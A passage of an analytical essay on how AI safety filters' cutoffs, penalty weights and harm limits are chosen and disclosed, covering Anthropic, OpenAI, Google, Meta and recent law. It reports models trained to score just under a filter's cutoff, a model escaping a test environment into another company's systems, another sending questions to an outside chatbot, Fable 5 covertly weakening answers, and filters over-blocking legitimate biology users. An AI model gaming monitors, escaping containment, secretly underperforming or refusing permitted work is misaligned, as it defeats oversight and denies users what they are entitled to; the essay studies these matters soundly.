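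To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful and permitted biology, asked internal and external experts to comment on them, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biologists. Anthropic offered them a separate verification program with more permissive filters.

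Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for missed harm. It said only, in its announcement, that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends). If the old classifier missed 1% of malicious biology requests, the new one could miss 1% or 10%, and fallbacks could still have dropped by 85%. Sharma and colleagues' earlier results show that retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once, so the change may not have reduced safety, but nobody outside the company can check without recall figures from before and after.

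How these changes look also depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic intends the filter to block dual-use biology, so blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus counts as correct. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests, 6,000 of them from scientists doing dual-use work. It has made 4,000 errors by Anthropic's definition and 10,000 by the definition used in the example of the two cutoffs. A developer can therefore lower its false positive rate by widening the definition of what the filter should block, without letting any more users through.

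Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, without giving the rates. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests blocked in those categories before an answer begins, but not for requests blocked that early in other categories. The filters also scan everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

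Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, which has stronger hacking abilities than Fable 5. Even so, it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which it attributed to updated safeguards.

### Comparing published error rates

OpenAI has published a higher recall than the 95% from Sharma and colleagues. Its monitor for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, blocked 98.7% of prompts related to biological risk in tests, according to Nerdschalk's *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*. Taken at face value, OpenAI's monitor missed 1.3% of harmful prompts and Anthropic's filter missed up to 5%, almost four times as many.

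The two figures don't support that conclusion. Anthropic's test used disguised requests about chemical weapons. Some of the disguises were new to the filter, and some were designed to defeat filters. A filter with 99% recall on plainly worded requests could easily do worse on that test than one with 95%. Recall also means little without the false positive rate at the same cutoff, since a filter that blocked everything would have 100% recall.

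The companies' filters also differ in their first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's is a fast classifier that only checks whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines what the first one flags. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing bad intent, so a topic filter may miss fewer harmful conversations, but it sends more innocent ones to the second stage. An error rate for one stage alone therefore wouldn't show how well either company's full system works.

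OpenAI's more recent descriptions of its aims are as general as Anthropic's. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the safeguards for that family of models are designed to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A filter that misses 1% of malicious requests and one that misses 20% could both fit that description, depending on who decides what is sufficient. OpenAI had turned on its biology safeguards for GPT-5 as a precaution. The *GPT-5* system card says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. With so much doubt about how much harm a missed request would cause, OpenAI could not have used that harm to calculate a cutoff with any confidence.

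Companies have a reason to keep some numbers private. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards, and an exact cutoff might be one of them. A miss rate on a private set of test questions would help an attacker much less, and Anthropic published such figures for its cyber filter.

### When training pushes answers toward the cutoff

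A filter's error rates apply to the kind of text they were measured on, and training can change what a chatbot writes. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for being helpful and for not triggering the filter. If extra detail makes an answer both more helpful and more suspicious, the most detailed answer that still passes earns the highest reward, and it scores just below the cutoff. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this is the worst place for an answer, because a small error by the filter is enough to let a harmful answer through or block a harmless one.

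They prove this under simple assumptions. Let t be the filter's harm score for an answer. As t rises, the value of showing the answer never rises and the value of blocking it never falls. The best cutoff is the score at which the two values are equal. Showing an answer that scores below the cutoff, or blocking one that scores above it, is worth at least as much as either choice at the cutoff. The system therefore does no better at the cutoff than at any other score, and usually does worse.

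Their remedy, called Boundary Guidance, adds a bonus for clear cases. With a cutoff of 0.5, the reward is

helpfulness + |t − 0.5|

An answer that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of only 0.05, while an answer that scores 0.05 or 0.95 gets 0.45. The formula rewards an obviously harmful answer as much as an obviously safe one, on the assumption that the filter will stop the harmful one.

Ball and Haupt trained four open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters this way and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers left after filtering. Average harmfulness fell for all four, and for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose slightly for two models and did not change significantly for the others. Training did move the Qwen model's answers to attack prompts away from the cutoff. After training, 97% of them scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, up from 87%.

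Relying on the filter to stop obvious harm is risky. In one variant, the researchers rewarded higher harm scores whenever the prompt looked unsafe, hoping the filter would catch the answers more easily. The models refused less, the filter did not catch everything, and harmfulness rose for three of the four models, nearly doubling from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest. The quality of the filter also mattered. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the score of a weaker filter alone, its helpfulness dropped from 2.99 to 2.10. Ball and Haupt also warn that their method could make some kinds of harm more common if the filter is confidently wrong about them, since a harmful answer wrongly scored at 0.02 earns almost the full bonus.

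The main experiments compare the new models with the original ones, not with models trained to avoid the filter. They show that moving answers away from the cutoff can help, but they don't measure how strongly ordinary training pushes answers toward it. Most of the original Qwen model's answers already got clear scores, so the problem may be small for models that were never trained against a filter.

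Where answers do cluster just below the cutoff, a small change to it has a large effect. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers score between 0.45 and 0.5 before training against the filter, and 15% do afterward. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.45 would block an additional 1% of answers from the original model but 15% from the trained one. A team that had measured the tradeoff on the original model would badly misjudge how much harm the change prevents and how many users it blocks. Replacing the filter could cause the same problem, because answers that the old filter scored as clearly safe might score close to the new one's cutoff. Ball and Haupt leave open how a model trained with one filter behaves with another, which matters for any company that retrains its filters as often as Anthropic did in 2026.

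## Who chooses these numbers?

Engineers set most of these numbers, but how much harm results also depends on people who may never see them. Annotators decide what counts as unsafe, product staff decide whether a model is ready for release, and executives can overrule both. Customers can sometimes change a filter's cutoff afterward.

### Engineers, annotators and launch staff

The driving researchers in Knox and colleagues' audit tuned their weights by trial and error. The Anthropic researchers who built the first constitutional classifiers set their own limits on how many innocent users the filter could block. Technical papers rarely state who picked a particular value or whether anyone had to approve it. The Llama 2 paper, for example, has dozens of authors and doesn't say which of them chose the refusal threshold of 0.15.

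The effect of a number an engineer chooses also depends on the annotators' labels. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, the cost model learned what to count as harmful from those labels, so stricter annotators would probably have led to a more cautious chatbot with the same training settings.

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticize how AI developers have handed this job to annotators. Their main example is Bai and colleagues' decision to let crowdworkers interpret "harmless" as they saw fit. Drawing on earlier research about data work, they argue that annotators have an incentive to give the ratings they think their employers want, and that those employers are mostly American or at least Western. Annotators who ignored that incentive would still be unlikely to represent the public. Companies don't normally tell users who did the rating, and some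 underpaid workers may have a language model do it for them.

The critics also object to the question annotators answer. When Anthropic replaced some human ratings with a language model's, it asked the model which of two answers was less harmful. One answer wins even if both are harmful, so such comparisons can't establish how much harm is acceptable. The instructions also told the model to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. Whoever wrote that phrase probably had more influence on the chatbot than any single annotator.

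This critique fits 2022 research better than some later methods. OpenAI's rule-based rewards start from a written policy, which leaves annotators less to interpret. But Mu and colleagues took that policy as given, so the decision moves from the annotators to whoever wrote the policy. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues rely on argument and earlier studies, and don't measure how much a different group of annotators would change a model's refusals.

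Even less is public about launch decisions. OpenAI explained why it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' misgivings, but not who made the decision. Anthropic likewise described the broad filters on Fable 5 as a company decision.

### Filters that customers adjust

Companies that sell access to their models let business customers choose some cutoffs. Google's *Safety settings* describes five adjustable filters in the Gemini API, which developers use to build Gemini models into their own software. They cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. For each one, the customer can block content with a high probability of being unsafe ("Block few"), a medium or high probability ("Block some"), or a low probability or higher ("Block most"). The customer can also turn the filter off.

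Google's default filter setting has become more permissive. In July 2024, it was "Block some" for every category. By November 2025, it was "Block none" in most categories for newer stable models, and the filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. Google's reason is that the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses.

Customers can therefore lose a filter without deciding to. If a company built an application on an older Gemini model without setting a level, switching to a newer model stops the application from blocking content in these categories, even if the company changes only the model's name. Whether more harmful content gets through depends on how much safer the newer model is.

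The standard filter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sorts prompts and answers by severity (safe, low, medium or high) and by default blocks anything medium or high. According to Microsoft, as of December 2025 all customers could change that threshold but needed approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones.

| | Gemini API | Azure |
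|---|---|---|
| What the filter grades | Probability that content is unsafe | Severity of the content |
| Main categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreaks | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm |
| Default | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Blocks medium and high severity |
| Most permissive setting without approval | Off | Blocks high severity only |
| What customers can't switch off | Protection against core harms, such as content that endangers children | The filters for the four main categories, without approval |

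Google warns that a filter based on probability can miss the worst content. For example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is more severe. Suppose one message has a 90% chance of causing a minor harm and another has a 10% chance of causing one 100 times as bad. The second message has about 11 times the expected harm, but "Block few" would stop the first and let the second through. Azure's customers choose the maximum severity they allow, but Microsoft presumably decides how high its classifier's confidence in a severity rating must be.

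Some choices that affect harm don't appear among the levels. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response includes an error message. Microsoft could have blocked these requests instead, but that would have made its customers' applications less reliable. A customer who wants every answer filtered has to check for the error message.

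A business that adjusts its own filter may know its users better than Google or Microsoft does. It will also hear more complaints from people it blocks than from people harmed by what it lets through, so it has a reason to choose a permissive setting.

### How Meta moved its thresholds

Meta's filters for Facebook and Instagram screen posts and comments, not a chatbot's answers, but their cutoffs involve the same tradeoff. Meta changed the cutoffs at least twice as a matter of policy, in opposite directions.

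The first change followed Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. Meta normally hid comments as hateful only if its system was 80% certain that they broke the rules. It lowered that threshold to 40% across part of the Middle East, and soon afterward to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. Senator Warren's office summarized these figures in a December 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, citing the Wall Street Journal.

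The Journal's article, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), attributes the first change to unnamed managers. They lowered the threshold again because hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories. Staff objected on an internal forum for Muslim employees, where one wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed". The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* reports that an engineer worried in internal messages that the order could introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content". It said it had since reversed the changes but did not say when.

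Meta also lowered the thresholds of a separate classifier, which removes violent and graphic posts, for content from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta told the board, which reviews its content decisions, that it was putting safety first, although this made wrongful removals more likely. More than two months after the attack, Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds.

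The board's case concerned a video showing injured and lifeless people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's system removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal automatically, because its classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rules. The old threshold might therefore have led to the same removal. After the board took up the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. The board accepted that a crisis can justify temporarily putting safety first, but not removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. The board made a binding ruling on the video but did not tell Meta what threshold to use.

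Zuckerberg announced the second change himself on January 7, 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) provides a transcript. Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff because the filters would catch less "bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post, however high the filter scored it.

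Zuckerberg argued that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He didn't say what the new thresholds would be or estimate how many harmful posts they would let through. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, was asked on Fox News whether the changes came from Zuckerberg or from the public. He said that what happens at Meta comes from Zuckerberg, but that the incoming Trump administration had created an opportunity. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* later criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily". Meta had not said publicly whether it had reviewed the changes' effects on human rights.

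The public record includes the percentages for 2023 but not the names of the people who chose them, and the names for 2025 but not the percentages.

### Can experts leave the choice to others?

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should be more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical matter, so Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

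The argument applies directly to a classifier. Suppose its scores are accurate probabilities, and let t be the cutoff. For a comment that scores exactly t, hiding it and showing it should be equally good, which means

(1 − t) × cost of hiding a harmless comment = t × cost of showing a harmful one

At a threshold of t, wrongly hiding a comment therefore counts as t/(1 − t) times as bad as wrongly showing one. At Meta's usual 80%, it counts as four times as bad. At 25%, it counts as a third as bad, so the relative weight on harmless speech fell by a factor of 12.

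Meta could also have had a purely factual reason for lowering the threshold. If hateful comments had become much more common than in the data used to calibrate the classifier, its scores would have been too low. If the odds that a comment was hateful had risen twelvefold, a comment scored at 25% would have had an 80% probability of being hateful. But the Journal reported that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian Arabic dialect, so the scores could have been wrong in either direction. Without data on the scores' accuracy, outsiders can't tell how much of the change made up for inaccurate scores and how much reflected a new judgment about which mistakes were worse.

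In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with very different consequences, so no single standard of "strong enough" would suit all of them.

A classifier is a good test of Jeffrey's proposal because its developer can measure the errors at every cutoff and publish them all. Here is an invented example for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

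| Cutoff | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 800 |

A game studio that considers a miss five times as bad as a wrongful block should choose a cutoff of 0.7. The best cutoff is 0.5 for a general-purpose assistant whose owner considers a miss 30 times as bad, and 0.3 for a children's tutor whose owner considers it 100 times as bad. The engineers who measured the errors don't need an opinion on these ratios. With this table, customers could choose a cutoff much more sensibly than with labels like "Block some".

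However, value judgments also affect the numbers in the table. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, opposes the idea that scientists should keep such judgments out of their assessment of evidence. In a 2000 paper, she used studies of whether dioxin causes cancer to show how value judgments enter before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumors, and how they classified the borderline slides affected which mistakes were more likely.

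Annotators who label borderline requests have the same problem. At a cutoff of 0.5, the filter in the example catches 85 of the 100 harmful requests. Suppose 20 of those 100 are borderline questions about chemistry, and the filter catches eight of them. If the annotators had labeled all 20 harmless, the same filter would have caught 77 of 80 harmful requests, raising its recall from 85% to 96%.

Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Publishing a classifier's test results likewise requires someone to decide that the test set is large and realistic enough. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real flaws in Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

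Jeffrey's division of labor works best for filters that customers can adjust. When a company sets one cutoff for the whole public, publishing the errors lets people criticize the choice but gives them no part in making it. The division is also harder to apply to training. Measuring a filter at another cutoff takes almost no extra work once the test set is labeled, while each additional value of a penalty coefficient requires another training run.

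### Giving more people a say

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want developers to state safety requirements and negotiate them with the people affected. They argue that developers risk paternalism and cultural imposition if they choose what a model should refuse without involving users or their representatives. They also prefer smaller models with limited purposes, partly because it is easier to say what such a model should and shouldn't do. Moving to such models would be a large change for companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot.

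Asking the public is a more modest step that developers have tried. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The participants didn't decide how often the model could break those principles, so the developers still chose the numbers used in training.

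A panel could discuss the numbers too. Using the table above, it could consider whether catching 15 more harmful requests is worth blocking 150 more harmless ones, which is the difference between cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.5. Its members would need to know what kinds of requests these were, but not how the classifier works.

The most obvious objection to a randomly chosen panel is its lack of expertise. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves, noting that crowdworkers may not know the research on harms from language models. A panel also couldn't estimate how much a missed answer would help someone build a biological weapon. That is a good reason to leave the estimates to specialists, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how many blocked students a given reduction in risk is worth. The two tasks are hardest to separate when specialists disagree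 by a factor of a thousand, because the panel would then have to decide whom to believe.

Consultation is also slow. Meta changed its comment filters within days of the October 2023 attack. The Oversight Board decided the hospital video case about a month after the user posted the video, even using an expedited procedure with five members and no public comments. A public panel couldn't have reacted in time, but it could have agreed beforehand on how far Meta may lower a threshold in an emergency and when the change expires. Such a rule would have made it harder for Meta to leave the lower thresholds in place for months without explanation.

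A panel could not discuss everything in public, because details such as which weapons questions a filter tends to miss would help attackers. The public could still debate the acceptable miss rate and the number of innocent users blocked, while a few vetted people checked the details in private. Everyone else would have to trust those people, and someone would have to choose them.

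## What must developers write down about them?

Customers, regulators and public panels can only discuss numbers that somebody has written down. Large AI developers publish two kinds of document that could include these numbers. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when a model has them. A system card reports a particular model's test results and safeguards. Both documents describe acceptable harm in words but usually omit the weights and cutoffs that affect how much harm occurs.

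### What the frameworks specify

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their purpose as keeping the risks of the most advanced models "at an acceptable level". The frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before its developer adds safeguards, but they don't define the acceptable level of risk.

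Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four such thresholds. A model reaches one if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches another if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose help a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. One way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for models to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

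At the weapons thresholds, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it does not quantify "significantly". Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and a new model raises it to 1 in 900. That 11% increase might seem insignificant, but if such an attack would kill a million people, it means about 110 additional expected deaths a year.

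The policy is more specific about filters. Anthropic's filters must be at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, which stopped over 95% of attacks in the company's tests. Someone with access to both versions could check this by running the same attacks on each. The requirement sets a minimum for safety, but it doesn't specify a cutoff or limit how many innocent users the filter may block.

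Anthropic promised more in its original policy than it does now. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

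That argument has some merit. If a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer, a strict cutoff at Anthropic blocks innocent users without preventing much harm. But every developer can say this about its competitors, and if they all loosen their limits to match one another, the least careful company sets the limit for everyone. Anthropic has also made some commitments to follow the stricter recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

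OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that means in practice. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

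A capability threshold can change what a company does even without a harm limit. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. One of its models had also recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons why the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release.

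Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines the abilities that could make a model a severe risk without further safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the latest version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on the company's own judgment.

The table compares these frameworks, together with system cards and similar safety reports from 2025 and 2026, with two open training recipes.

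| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level of harm | In words ("significantly more likely") | In words ("sufficiently minimize") | In words | Not stated |
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safeguard error rates | Some, such as for Fable 5's cyber filter | Some, such as for o3's biology monitor | Some, such as how often a model's reasoning left out its shortcuts | Safety scores for the model, which comes without a filter |
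| Reward and KL weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filter cutoffs as numbers | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Reasons given | General, such as launching sooner | General, such as precaution | General | Mostly performance and stability |

The companies do publish exact numbers about their procedures, which outsiders can compare with events. In August 2026, OpenAI told staff that they are expected to pause a training activity if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On September 20, a model in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timeline, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and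 a half hours to stop the work. If the August rule applied to this alarm, the company missed the deadline by about two hours. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Published numbers also make it easier to notice when a company drops one. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) reproduces a 2024 admission that it had not explicitly designed some of its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer its policy called for. The buffer was meant to keep a model trained with up to six times as much effective computing power below the dangerous level. Anthropic concluded that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence and updated the policy accordingly. That may have been the right decision, and anyone can read the reason for it. When a closed developer changes a penalty coefficient, outsiders normally see neither the change nor the reason.

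### Open recipes

In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data, code and settings for a family of chat models. The settings include the KL weights they tried in reinforcement learning, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the reward of 10 points for a correct answer.

The recipe doesn't specify a minimum level of safety. The smallest model's safety score, an average of six tests, was 93.1 after supervised training. It fell to 87.2 after training on pairs of answers and to 85.5 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its average across all benchmarks rose from 60.4 to 64.8.

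Safety was one of 12 equally weighted entries in that average, so a 7.6-point drop in safety lowered the average by only 0.6 points. A 12.2-point gain on a mathematics test more than offset it. A team that chose between versions by the average alone would treat a point of safety as worth the same as a point of mathematics. The equal weights can affect which model a team releases, even though they don't appear in the training formula.

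Open recipes also let outside researchers measure how a training stage affects safety. They could track Olmo 3's rate of unsafe answers through each stage because Ai2 had published the intermediate versions, whereas only Anthropic could do that for Fable 5.

Open projects tend to publish the numbers without a harm limit. Closed companies keep the numbers private and don't publish a harm limit either; the thresholds they publish are for what a model can do. Some large companies disclose more in their research papers than in their policies. Meta published Llama 2's refusal threshold with its precision and recall, and Anthropic's researchers stated how many innocent users their first classifiers could block.

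An open project has less reason to promise a harm limit, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it or run it without a filter. It could still state one for the version it releases.

### What the law requires

Of these laws, Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making developers state a safety requirement. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider of a system that screens job applicants, for example, might have to decide what share of qualified applicants the system may wrongly reject, then test whether it stays below that share. By contrast, the researchers on autonomous driving in Knox and colleagues' audit tuned their weights without first choosing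 an acceptable crash rate.

Under the Act, the provider chooses the thresholds, which must be appropriate to the system's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it.

Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document, among other things, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimize, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Annex XI requires much the same from providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

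It isn't clear which parameters the two annexes refer to. Annex XI also requires a model's number of parameters, which clearly refers to the billions of values it learns in training, and a provider could read the other phrase the same way. The duty to explain key design choices would still seem to cover a penalty coefficient or KL weight that substantially changes how often a model gives harmful answers.

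A voluntary code of practice helps providers of general-purpose models show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, companies with systemic-risk models should define measurable risk tiers or other acceptance criteria, and explain why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. They should apply the criteria with a safety margin and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include estimates of how likely it is to cause harm. A company can therefore follow the code with capability thresholds like the existing ones, as long as it explains why they are adequate.

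California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of several kinds of incident, such as a biological weapon attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must describe how they set capability thresholds and choose safeguards, but the law sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

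OpenAI wrote a separate document for these rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the new document's foundation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new document defines systemic risk using the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. California's law therefore made OpenAI address much smaller disasters than its own policy did, though still without a limit on their probability.

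SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says that a filter will miss no more than 1% of a fixed set of attacks, a test can prove a violation. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework only promises to minimize risk sufficiently.

Developers who make a material change to their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't clearly require this for a change to a filter. Anthropic could probably have replaced Fable 5's biology filter in August without changing its framework, since its policy compares filters with an earlier version and doesn't mention cutoffs.

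New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, went further. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill didn't define "unreasonable" numerically either, but regulators and courts could have decided what it meant in particular cases. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Under the amended law, developers mainly have to follow the policies they write.

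| Rule | Scope | What is public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | Little; authorities can request the documentation | Due in August 2026; under a delay negotiated in May 2026, applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations | A summary of training content; the AI Office can request the rest | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
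| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it and have systemic-risk models | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | In use since 2025; voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with over 10^26 calculations; main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Framework, with redactions | Takes effect in January 2027 |

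### Fable 5's undisclosed limits

One paragraph of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 described a limit that users could not see. When asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer. Users saw a notice when the biology and cybersecurity filters had a different model answer, but not when this limit applied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers began protesting within hours of the launch on June 9.

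Several critics objected to the secrecy. Lambert, who had until recently led work at Ai2, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an "under the table" way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, thought the limits would also hold back medical research that depends on AI.

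Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. It estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in every million. As with the biology filter, the share could be much higher for the people most affected. If AI developers sent 1,000 of those million requests, including all 300 affected ones, 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer.

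Hiding the limit also made its mistakes harder to find. Without a notice, a programmer who gets a poor answer may blame the model, or trust the answer and build an experiment on it, instead of complaining that the filter blocked a harmless request. Anthropic would then receive fewer complaints that could help it correct the cutoff, and researchers comparing models would underestimate Fable 5.

By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the limits visible, though it kept the restriction. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives, which users might see more of while it adjusted the classifiers.

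The system card's paragraph made the protest possible, but it was in a 319-page document that few users would open. Disclosure in a system card is useful to researchers and journalists, but a user whose answer has been weakened needs to be told in the conversation.

### Recording the number with the reason

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed a format for connecting a tuning parameter to the reason for it. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, they suggest that developers keep a living document about what a system is trained to optimize. The document covers the goal, known ways the system could fail, the people affected, the details of the reward, and how the developers test the system. It also lists the events that should trigger a review and includes a log of each revision.

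An entry for a chatbot might look like this, using the 1% limit on weapons instructions from the first section:

> We raised the penalty coefficient from 10 to 20. With the coefficient at 10, the model gave usable weapons instructions on 28 of 2,000 test prompts, above the limit of 20 prompts. With the coefficient at 20, it did so on 10 prompts. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose from 2% to 3%. The head of safety approved the change. We will review it when we next replace the reward model.

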